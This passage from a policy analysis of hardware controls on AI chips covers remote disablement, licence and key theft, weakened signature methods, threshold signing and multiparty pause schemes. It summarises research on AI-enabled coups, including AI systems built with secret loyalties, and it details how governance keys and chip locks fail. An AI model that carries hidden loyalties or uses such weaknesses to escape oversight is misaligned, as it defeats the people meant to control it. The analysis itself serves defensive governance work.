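| Cloud access | Minutes to days | Move to another provider, if one will accept it |
| Permission for installed chips to run | At once, or when stored licences run out | Attack the hardware, or do without |

Suppose a country has just enough chips to train a frontier model, then loses access to new ones. If the computation used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, the country will have about a sixteenth of what it needs after two years. That is a severe penalty, but all its installed chips will still work, whereas a remote switch could cut its computing power to zero within a week.

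The end of a contract also tends to come with warning. Ukraine's agreement with the US government for access to Starshield expires in 2027, and a Ukrainian diplomat said in early November 2026 that Kyiv was urgently seeking talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Both sides could foresee a refusal to renew, whereas the October speed limit took effect without notice.

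Cloud access is the exception, because a provider can cut off a customer almost immediately. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others, but this fails if the same government can give orders to all of them. Premise 4 is close to false for a firm that already rents its computing from American clouds, because a switch in the chips would add little to the provider's power to close the account. The premise is true for a state that bought its own chips to avoid that dependence.

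### Buyers for whom the argument holds

"At some point" in premise 2 is a weak condition, so a buyer also needs to know how likely misuse is in any given year. Suppose the chance is 3% a year, or about 14% over a chip's five-year life. If one misuse would cost the buyer three years' worth of the chips' advantage over the next-best alternative, the expected loss each year is 9% of that year's advantage, and most businesses would still buy the chips.

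An army should not judge the risk by a yearly average, because the holder is most likely to use the switch in a war or a diplomatic crisis, when the army needs its computers most. The argument is therefore convincing for a state that owns its chips, uses them for urgent work and might one day quarrel with the holder, but not for every state and firm. A Malaysian company that runs chatbots on rented GPUs, for example, could reasonably accept the risk and keep a second supplier.

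### The domestic version

A government could also use remote disablement at home, against an opposition party, a newspaper or the legislature's own systems. Vendors could misuse their control over chips too. A chipmaker that also develops AI models, as Google does, could slow a competitor's chips just before a product launch. Competition authorities might punish the chipmaker years later, but by then the competitor could have lost the market.

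Unlike a foreign state, a newspaper can't retaliate against misuse and can only go to court. Governments can already seize computers, but they need officers willing to enter the building and usually a warrant, and other people can see it happen. Withholding a licence takes only one official and perhaps an excuse about a technical fault.

Someone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could gain a decisive advantage in planning,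 weapons or hacking.

Their recommendations include sharing the most capable systems among several stakeholders and buying AI for critical government functions from several independent providers. These proposals mainly concern AI systems, but they also give a reason to fear a central switch in the chips. A president, a legislature and a supreme court might use models from three different developers. But if all three models run on chips whose licences the president's officials issue, the president can end up with the only model that works.

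The same analysis also gives a reason for some control over chips. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call for stronger government oversight of frontier AI projects. If a project's leader turned its AI systems against the state, overseers would need a way to stop a data centre whose staff no longer obeyed them, such as a licence that outsiders could withhold. This supports a switch outside the project leader's control, but not one that the head of government controls alone.

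Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing power. As one guardrail, they suggest exempting small-scale computing. That would protect a newspaper with a few servers of its own, and perhaps a legislature, but not if they rented time in a large data centre that needed a licence. They also want procedural safeguards on every control, but a court order restoring a licence helps an opposition party only if it comes before the election.

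### The dilemma

To enforce rules against an unwilling owner, a chip must stop even if the owner does everything possible to keep it running. The same chip cannot also protect that owner from abuse by the same key-holder, because it would then have to keep running despite anything the key-holder did to stop it. The chip can check only whether it has a valid signature, so it is in exactly the same state whether a licence is withheld from a developer who broke a treaty or from a newspaper that embarrassed a minister.

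Giving owners more time reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. An owner allowed to store 30 days of licences could keep running through any abusive shutdown shorter than that. But 100,000 H100s at peak speed can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so an owner who decided to break the agreement could complete two forbidden runs before the chips stopped. With a three-day store, the regulator could interrupt the first run, but a hostile regulator could also stop a hospital's computers within three days.

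The conflict also affects some owners more than others. If a well-equipped state could break a lock in six months but a company could not, the lock would restrain companies but states could escape it. That might suit export control, where the target is often a smuggler. It would work poorly for enforcing a treaty between major powers, and it would leave domestic critics, who have no chip laboratory to break it with, unprotected.

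Escaping the dilemma requires the chip's decision to depend on something that neither the owner nor any single key-holder controls. A second signature from a party with different interests would meet that condition as long as the party stayed independent, but supposedly neutral bodies have been captured before.

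## Theft or compromise of governance keys

Even if a key-holder never abuses its power, someone can still steal its key. A chip cannot distinguish a thief who has copied the secret key from the legitimate issuer. If one key governs every chip, a single theft undermines the whole system.

### Freeing every chip, or stopping them

Someone who steals a licence-signing key can issue valid licences to every chip that accepts that key. Smugglers and treaty-breakers could then run their chips indefinitely. But the thief could not stop anyone's chips, because the real issuer would still have a copy of the key and could keep renewing licences. To cause a shutdown, the thief would also have to destroy the issuer's copy and every backup.

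A thief who stole the key that signs stop commands could halt every connected chip that accepts that key, but could not free any chip from its restrictions. A stolen firmware-signing key would be worse than a stolen stop-command or licence-signing key. Its thief could remove the licence check, add an off-switch, or replace the issuer's public key, locking the issuer out. The only obstacle is getting the false firmware onto the chips, which requires owners to install it or a break-in at their data centres.

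The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers could exploit hardware-enabled governance mechanisms to make all US-made chips useless, along with the systems that depend on them. This is a serious objection to stop commands and to firmware that one company can sign. It is a much weaker objection to expiring licences, because a thief could not use a stolen signing key to stop a licensed chip.

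Forged licences are harder to notice than a shutdown, because a halted data centre is obvious within minutes, while an owner who benefits from a forged licence has reason to keep quiet. An issuer could look for forgeries by comparing the computing time each chip reports with the time it was licensed for. This check is reliable only if the chip's own secret key, which signs the report, is secure.

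### Central keys and the keys inside chips

| Secret key | Usual holder | What a thief can do | How far the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing key | The issuer | Free chips | Every chip that accepts the key |
| Stop-command key | The issuer | Halt connected chips | Every connected chip that accepts the key |
| Firmware-signing key | The chipmaker | Free, halt or take over chips | Every chip that receives the thief's firmware |
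| Key that certifies chips' identities | The chipmaker | Pass off any device as a genuine chip | Everyone who relies on the maker's certificates |
| A chip's own secret key | That chip | Impersonate the chip | One chip, if no two chips share a key |

Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. An extracted key lets its holder send false reports, such as a false location, that appear to come from that chip, but it cannot be used to sign a licence or a stop command for any other chip. To fake reports from 10,000 chips, an attacker would have to extract 10,000 keys. If the maker had put the same key in every chip in a batch, extracting it once would be enough to fake reports from the whole batch.

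The damage from a stolen key also depends on what the verifier checks. If the verifier identifies each chip, a copied key soon raises suspicion, because the same chip appears to be in two places or to do twice the work it could. If the verifier checks only whether a chip is genuine, an attacker can use one extracted key to pass off any number of machines as genuine. Anonymous location reports, which protect a country from having its computing power mapped, therefore make each extracted key more valuable.

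### Thefts of central keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signatures browsers rely on to confirm which public key belongs to which website. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. The attack became public in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. By then, someone had used the Google certificate to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

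Browser makers responded by rejecting everything DigiNotar had signed, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Cutting off a stolen key also cuts off its legitimate users. Many Dutch government websites relied on DigiNotar's certificates, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request.

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia, including the private keys for two of its code-signing certificates. Nvidia used these certificates to sign Windows drivers, and there is no public evidence that the group also got the key for GPU firmware. The theft became public within days because the group boasted about it, and malicious programs signed with the certificates soon appeared. Both certificates had already expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Blocking the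 certificates outright would also have blocked genuine Nvidia drivers, so Microsoft pointed administrators to optional rules instead.

Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming GPUs. Much like a governance mechanism, the limit restricted what owners could do with chips they had bought, and it was enough to make Nvidia's signing systems a target. Nvidia had accidentally undone an early version of the limit in 2021 by releasing a driver meant for internal development.

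In 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that let people into their email. It read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary, whose department enforces the export controls on chips. The intrusion lasted at least a month before the State Department, one of the victims, spotted it in its logs. Microsoft then replaced the key within about two weeks.

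The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after one replacement caused a major outage, and it had no automatic system for doing it. A flaw also let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, give access to government ones. Microsoft never established how or when the group got the key, so the theft may have happened long before the intrusion.

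The closest parallel to a leak of chip governance keys is the leak of PC firmware keys. In spring 2023 a ransomware group stole data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published it. The security firm Binarly found that the data included keys used on 116 MSI products for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot. Boot Guard checks the manufacturer's public key against a fingerprint stored permanently in fuses, so MSI could not replace the key on machines it had already sold.

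Binarly reported another leak in July 2024. Several manufacturers had shipped hundreds of PC models with a test key from the firmware supplier AMI that was labeled as not to be trusted. Somebody had posted the secret half of the key online in 2022, where it went unnoticed for months. This key was in rewritable memory, so manufacturers could replace it on any machine whose owner installed an update.

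These recoveries depended mainly on where the public key was stored. Microsoft could change its own servers in two weeks, and browser makers could reach most users through updates. MSI had no remedy for the machines already in use, and a regulator would have none for chips already in use if the governance key were stored in fuses.

### Guarding and replacing a key

The usual protection for a valuable key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally and never releases the key. The module prevents copying, but it will sign whatever an authorised computer sends it. DigiNotar's modules didn't help once the intruder controlled the computers connected to them. A module that also limits and logs the number of signatures would at least show how many false signatures to look for.

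A key is safer still offline, but a licence issuer can't keep its everyday key there, because 100,000 chips with one-week licences need about 14,000 signatures a day. The issuer can instead keep a root key in a vault and use it a few times a year to authorise a temporary key that signs the licences. The chip needs to store only the root key's fingerprint. A thief who took the temporary key could forge licences only until chips stopped accepting it.

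Revocation means getting chips to stop accepting a key, and whether it works depends on what the stolen key lets the thief do. Chip owners will gladly install a revocation notice if the thief can halt their chips. But customers who buy forged licences from the thief will keep the notice off their chips, and the real issuer can't force them to accept it because they no longer need the issuer's licences.

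An expiry date avoids this problem only if the chip can track the date. Petrie's firmware licences count clock cycles, which measure how long a chip has been running but not what day it is. O'Gara and colleagues include real-time clocks and secure power sources in their list of components for such mechanisms. With a trustworthy clock, a chip could reject a three-month key after three months without any outside contact. But the clock would have to keep running while the machine was off, and it would give the owner another part to attack.

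Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule even if nobody suspects a theft. It limits the harm from undetected thefts. Storm-0558's forgeries would have failed in 2023 if Microsoft had retired the key as planned. But Microsoft's outage shows why organisations put rotation off. If a regulator made a mistake while rotating a licence key, every chip could stop when its current licence ran out. Issuers should therefore let the old and new keys overlap, even though this gives a thief slightly more time to use a stolen key.

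Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage from a theft. If one million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, the theft of one key would affect 50,000 chips. This works only if the keys are kept in different places under different staff, since one break-in at a shared vault could take all 20. If each key were split among several holders, stealing one holder's share would not be enough to use it.

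### A public key fixed in silicon

All these measures become harder when the chip's wiring or fuses determine which public key it accepts. A fuse can change only once, so nobody can overwrite the fingerprint of a stolen key with that of a new one.

Designers can allow three key replacements over the chip's life by storing the fingerprints of, say, four keys at the factory and later burning another fuse to retire each one. The issuer must keep the spare secret keys safe from the start and away from the one in use. Spares protect only against theft. If all four keys use the same signature method, a weakness found in it may compromise them all.

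### When the mathematics weakens

That possibility became much less remote in 2026. RSA, one of the most widely used signature methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to make it. That number is part of the public key, and anyone who factors it can work out the secret key.

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored an 896-bit challenge number with the help of the AI model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days and that the work ran on idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026) puts the computation at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs.

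By the usual formula for the best public factoring method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. That is around 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs if the work divides evenly. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found ways to further reduce the computation needed for attacks on 1024-bit keys, including forging signatures. A 2048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work as Weis's 896-bit number, or about a trillion GPU-years. These results therefore rule out 1024-bit keys for a governance mechanism, but not 2048-bit keys.

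The joint announcement of 5 December 2026 by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI is harder to interpret. The companies said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Neither company nor the US government has named the affected methods or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

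Nobody outside a small group can therefore tell whether the findings would help forge a signature. If they did, an attacker could compute a secret key from the public one without breaking in anywhere. Keeping the key in a vault or security module would not protect it, and there would be no theft to detect.

It also matters who knows about the discovery. The companies told the US government first, and Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Keeping the details secret is sensible while people replace vulnerable systems, but a foreign state whose chips rely on one of today's signature methods now has to wonder whether the US government could forge the signatures, even if an international body holds the key.

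### Choosing a signature for a chip that lasts years

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, which could require costly hardware replacement (*NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, reposted by Design & Reuse). Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. A chip sold in 2028 and used for five years would still be in use after the 2030 deadline.

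According to Ansari, the blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch check licences with compact circuits for ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, and the circuits could not switch to another method. An ECDSA signature at the usual security level takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, needs 2,420. Using ML-DSA would require a larger checking circuit in every block. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks needs its own licence, it would also increase the size of one renewal from 0.6 to 24 megabytes per chip.

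In late November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems about lattices, the regular grids of points on which ML-DSA's security depends. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA this way. For comparison, the old US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is about 2^86. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the method has an advantage only on structures far larger than those in the standards.

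So there is no reason to abandon ML-DSA now, but the Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack soon. HAWK, another candidate for post-quantum signatures, had already lost much of its strength in July to an attack described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A designer who must choose one signature method today for a chip that will still be running in 2033 is taking a real risk.

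Signatures built only from hash functions, which are also used to fingerprint firmware, don't depend on lattices or factoring. They suit firmware better than licences because firmware needs fewer signatures. In LMS, one standard scheme, a single key of the largest size can make about 33 million signatures. Weekly licences for a million chips would use it up in under eight months, unless the issuer linked several keys together. The signer must also never reuse any of the key's one-time parts, which makes ordinary backups dangerous because a restored copy might repeat one. A newer standard, SLH-DSA, removes both restrictions, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long.

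The general remedy is crypto agility, which NIST defines as the ability to replace cryptographic methods, including those in hardware and firmware, while keeping systems secure and running. But if firmware can replace a governance mechanism's signature method, whoever signs the firmware can replace it with one that accepts anything. A hard-wired check avoids this problem, but nobody can repair it.

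Replacing the chips would work for owners who want secure locks. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that cannot support post-quantum cryptography. An owner who resents a licence requirement has an incentive to keep a vulnerable chip, because forgeable licences make it worth more to that owner than a secure one.

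A hard-wired check could instead require two signatures based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a hash-based method. Caliptra already pairs two methods on its identity certificates, and the Review Group recommends such combinations more generally. A forger would then have to break both methods, so the check would remain secure without an update if only one were broken. However, the circuit would be larger, and the issuer would have to safeguard two secret keys, because losing either would leave it unable to renew any licence.

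## Splitting a key among several holders

Several holders can share control of a chip by each signing with their own key, or by splitting one key and using their shares to produce a signature jointly. Either way, stealing one holder's key or share is not enough to authorize the chip. In a t-of-n scheme, any t of the n holders can produce what the chip accepts, but fewer than t cannot. The earlier example, in which any three of five states can license a chip, is a 3-of-5 scheme.

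### Several signatures or one

A chip can check separate signatures on a licence by storing every holder's public key and counting the valid signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes this method for firmware updates.

A threshold signature scheme splits the signing key among several holders outside the chip. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature, as if there were a single issuer. The holders produce that signature through a joint calculation that works only if at least t of them take part.

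| | Separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | n public keys | One public key |
| What the chip checks | t signatures | One signature |
| Contact between holders | None needed | Needed to create the key and to sign |
| Who signed | Anyone can see | The signature does not show it |
| Replacing a holder | Somebody must change the chip's list of keys | The holders issue new shares, and the chip stays the same |

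If each holder signed separately, the signatures would show who had approved a disputed shutdown. A threshold signature looks the same whichever holders made it, so the holders would have to keep their own trustworthy records of who approved.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a paper on installing new software on robots, uses separate signatures for approval by parties such as a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator. It rejects threshold signatures for now because a smaller signature doesn't justify the extra communication between signers. That seems right for a robot, but a chip with its public key in the wiring is a harder case because nobody can edit its list of holders when a state joins or leaves the agreement.

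### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing. It works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and writes the formula f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10, and holders 2 to 5 receive 15, 22, 31 and 42. The key is f(0), the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it from their shares:

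3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 22 = 7

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which holders take part. Holders 1 and 2 cannot find the key by themselves, because a parabola can pass through their two points and cross the axis anywhere. With ordinary whole numbers, they would still learn in this case that the key is odd. To prevent this, Shamir's scheme keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime.

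Secret sharing protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign a licence, three holders would have to bring their shares to one computer and rebuild the key there. Whoever controlled that computer could copy the key and sign later licences without the other holders. The dealer who split the key also knew all of it, and nobody can prove that the dealer kept no copy.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

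Threshold signing removes the need to rebuild the key. The best-known method, FROST, produces Schnorr signatures, in which the signer multiplies the secret key by a number derived from the message, then adds a random number to hide the product. If the key is 7, the number derived from the message is 4, and the random number is 16, the signer gets 4 × 7 + 16 = 44.

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can reach 44 without anyone calculating 7. They choose random numbers of their own, say 5, 9 and 2, which add up to 16. Each then multiplies its share by 4 and by its multiplier, and adds its random number:

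- Holder 1: 4 × 3 × 10 + 5 = 125
- Holder 2: 4 × (−3) × 15 + 9 = −171
- Holder 3: 4 × 1 × 22 + 2 = 90

The three results add up to 44. The random numbers hide the shares, so the holders can send their results to each other safely.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) gives the full specification, including protections this example omits. Signing takes two rounds because the holders must exchange disguised versions of their random numbers before they can calculate the number derived from the message, but they can do the first round in advance. Another edition of the specification, *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST*, describes one variant as compatible with ordinary verifiers for EdDSA, a common signature method, so a chip that already checks EdDSA signatures would need no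 new circuit.

A dishonest holder can still spoil an attempt by sending a wrong number. According to *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023), the honest holders can then identify who sent it, but they have to abandon the attempt. With five holders and a threshold of three, two dishonest holders could spoil at most two attempts if the others excluded each one after identifying them. The delay would be a nuisance for a weekly licence but could matter for an urgent stop command.

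FROST has a more serious drawback for chips that last years, because it produces Schnorr signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) also covers post-quantum schemes, but a designer can use ML-DSA without any special protocol by requiring separate signatures from the holders. This makes renewals larger. In Petrie's design with 10,000 security blocks, three ML-DSA signatures for each block would bring one renewal to about 73 megabytes per chip.

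### A key that nobody has ever held

*Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023) describes two ways to create a FROST key. A trusted dealer can create it, or the holders can create it jointly through distributed key generation, which needs no dealer.

In joint generation, each holder picks a random number and uses Shamir's method to split it into shares for all five holders. Each holder then adds up the five shares it has received, including one from itself. The totals are shares of a key equal to the sum of the five random numbers, though nobody ever calculates that sum. The holders also publish disguised values that let anyone work out the public key that goes into the chip.

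A similar procedure lets the holders replace their shares without changing the key, so they could admit a new state to the group even if the public key were in the chip's wiring. Petrie's embedded off-switch would then no longer tie a chip to its original issuer for life. But the old shares would still work together. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders who had secretly kept theirs could go on signing, so at least three of the five must destroy their old shares.

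### Who can act and who can block

When a signature requires t of n holders, any n − t + 1 of them, known as a blocking group, can prevent it by refusing to sign. Whether the power to sign or to block is more dangerous depends on what the signature does.

| | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders needed to sign | 3 | 4 |
| Holders needed to block | 3 | 2 |
| Stop command: how many can shut chips down | 3, by signing | 4, by signing |
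| Stop command: how many can prevent a shutdown | 3, by refusing | 2, by refusing |
| Expiring licence: how many can keep chips running | 3, by signing | 4, by signing |
| Expiring licence: how many can shut chips down | 3, by refusing | 2, by refusing |

Raising the threshold from three to four of the five holders makes a shutdown harder if chips obey stop commands, but easier if they need licences to keep running. A government that asks for a higher threshold as a safeguard against shutdown could therefore end up less protected. A blocking group can also form by accident, for example if two holders have technical failures in the same week.

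In a group of n holders, the number needed to sign and the number needed to block a signature always add up to n + 1, or six for a group of five. For a fixed number of holders, making it harder to abuse the key by signing therefore makes it easier to abuse it by refusing to sign. Both numbers can rise only if holders are added. A 5-of-9 scheme takes five holders to sign and five to block, but the holders must guard nine shares.

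Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest protecting owners from abuse by having chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. Those states could then shut down a chip only if all of them refused to license it. But each state could also license its own forbidden training run, so the scheme would lose most of its power to enforce a treaty.

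The holders need not have equal weight. Suppose signing requires seven of nine shares, with two large states holding three each and three smaller states holding one each. Signing then takes both large states and at least one smaller one, so either large state can block a signature alone, and the three smaller states can block it together. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on an individual veto, because otherwise the others could combine against them.

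### How much splitting reduces the risk

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of each holder, whether by hacking, bribery or threats, independently of the others. With one holder, the attacker has a 5% chance of being able to sign. With a 3-of-5 scheme, the attacker needs at least three holders. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of getting four or five brings the total to about 0.12%, less than a fortieth of the risk with one holder.

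| Scheme | Chance that the attacker can sign | Chance that the attacker can block |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Splitting a key badly can be worse than not splitting it. If all five holders must sign each licence, an attacker who controls any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and this is more than four times as likely as with a single issuer. Copying a holder's share, like stealing a copy of a licence key, does not let an attacker block licences.

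The figure of 0.12% also depends on the period it covers. If each holder faces a 5% risk of theft every year and nobody notices the thefts, the attacker can collect shares over a chip's five-year life and has about an 8% chance of holding at least three by the end. If the holders replace their shares every year and destroy the old ones, the attacker needs three from the same year, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%. Replacement doesn't help if the attacker still controls a holder's computer and can copy the new share.

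All these figures assume that the holders fail independently, which is unlikely if they buy the same equipment or answer to the same government.

### Multiparty control of training runs

Sastry and colleagues apply the idea to individual training runs, in a proposal they call speculative and consider only for extreme cases. AI chips would start a large job only after every designated party had signed it. In a domestic version, those parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They cite the precedent of permissive action links, locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to release them. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the people who unlock a nuclear weapon serve the same government, while the parties to an AI treaty may be rivals.

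They also warn that requiring everyone's approval stops a reckless developer from acting alone but lets any single party hold up a useful project. A party also needs to know what a training run is for before judging it, and the developer may want to keep that secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest further work on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how to choose the signatories or how much delay their approval would cause.

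Aarne and Petrie prefer to share control over general rules and use different thresholds for different decisions. In their basic design, every approving state must sign a new ruleset, which expires after perhaps three months. If the states cannot agree on a replacement, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current one. With five states, any one could veto a new ruleset, but three would have to refuse an extension before the chips stopped.

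Under this arrangement, three of the five states could secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in their own data centres after all five had approved a stricter one. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting rules. They leave the details to further research.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

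In January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a way to pause AI development worldwide. His *d/acc* (2025) suggests that industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, should keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which should have no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Buterin would turn to this only if making people legally liable for harm from AI were not enough.

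Each of Petrie's licences is issued either for one named chip or in response to a random number from one security block. Buterin's signatures would instead be the same for every device, and the signed licence might contain little more than the week's number. The issuers would not need to know which chips existed or where they were, and owners could get the signatures from a website, a radio broadcast or a neighbour.

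Because the same signature works everywhere, the three bodies could not shut down one country, a competitor or a newspaper while leaving everyone else's chips running. Buterin worries that governments would exempt their own armed forces from a pause imposed by law, even though he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Such an exemption would be difficult under his scheme, because a signature that restarted a military data centre would also restart everyone else's.

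That protection depends on everyone being able to get the signature. During a pause, the three bodies could secretly sign a licence and give it only to a favoured army, as long as nobody leaked the signature. Buterin mentions the option of making chips check for proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can copy. This check should probably be mandatory.

Every chip must also accept the same public keys. Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage if a key is stolen, but it would let the holders stop one batch without stopping the rest. If each batch went to a different country, the scheme would no longer be all-or-nothing. Distributing every batch at random among buyers would largely solve this. Aarne and Petrie recommend random distribution for another reason, which is to prevent anyone from arranging to buy a whole batch of sabotaged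 chips.

The same feature makes Buterin's scheme of little use against a single violator. If one company exceeded a treaty's training limit, the three bodies could stop its chips only by stopping everyone's, including those in hospitals. Few violations would justify that, so the threat would do little to deter the company. The scheme also can't disable only smuggled chips, because they would accept the same weekly signature as legitimate ones. It is suited to a general emergency, and a treaty would need inspections, fines or licences for particular chips to deal with individual violators.

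If all three signatures are required, any one body can start a pause by refusing to sign. If each body independently had a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance that the attacker could stop the world's industrial AI chips would be about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower that to 0.7%, but two bodies would then have to refuse to start a pause. A pause would also hurt some countries much more than others. A state with few AI chips might gain from a worldwide stop that set its rivals back a year.

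Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may be possible on a laptop five years later. As with other licensing schemes, whoever holds the firmware-signing key may be able to remove the check.

### The internet's root key

A weekly signature for all chips would need only 52 signings a year, few enough for people to meet in person and use keys they otherwise keep offline. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, already works somewhat like this. A single root key is at the top of the signature system that protects DNS records from forgery. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 ceremonies between June 2010 and April 2026, usually four a year. At a typical ceremony, participants use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months.

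The ceremonies take place at two secure sites in the United States. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the key. These officers come from separate organisations with no ties to the companies that run the root. Backups of the root key are encrypted, and the key that decrypts them is split by secret sharing among seven other outsiders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. Each must prove every year that they still have their share. The ceremonies are broadcast live, and audit footage is published.

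The DNS root signing ceremonies are good evidence that people from separate organisations can guard an important key for many years, replace members who leave and keep to a timetable, but much weaker evidence that they can restrain the operator. The operator's devices hold the root key unsplit, and the officers control only access to the smart cards that activate those devices. LACNIC's *An Singular Anecdote about the DNS Root Zone Signing Ceremony*, an officer's account, describes separate safes for the device and the cards, and says that the device cannot work without the community's representatives.

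However, the officers have no real veto. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) instructs staff to film the event and drill open the safe deposit boxes if the officers cannot attend and a deadline is near. This is sensible for the internet, where the main fear is that signatures will run out, but rival states sharing a licence key would want a veto that nobody could bypass. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, from a 2008 US government consultation, shows an option closer to that, in which several operators would each hold a share of the root key itself.

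The DNS ceremonies also show how signing in advance changes who has control. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants signed nine months of working keys at once, and the next ceremony was not until February 2021. The policy lets the operator store such extra signatures and release them when needed. If Buterin's three bodies signed 13 weeks of licences at a quarterly meeting and published them immediately, none of them could start a pause until those licences ran out. If they instead gave the licences to a custodian to release week by week, the custodian alone could stop every chip.

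## Collusion among key-holders and capture by one of them

A threshold scheme checks only whether enough key-holders have signed, not whether they decided independently. If a chip needs licences from three of five holders, it will accept three valid signatures even if one government told all three holders what to sign.

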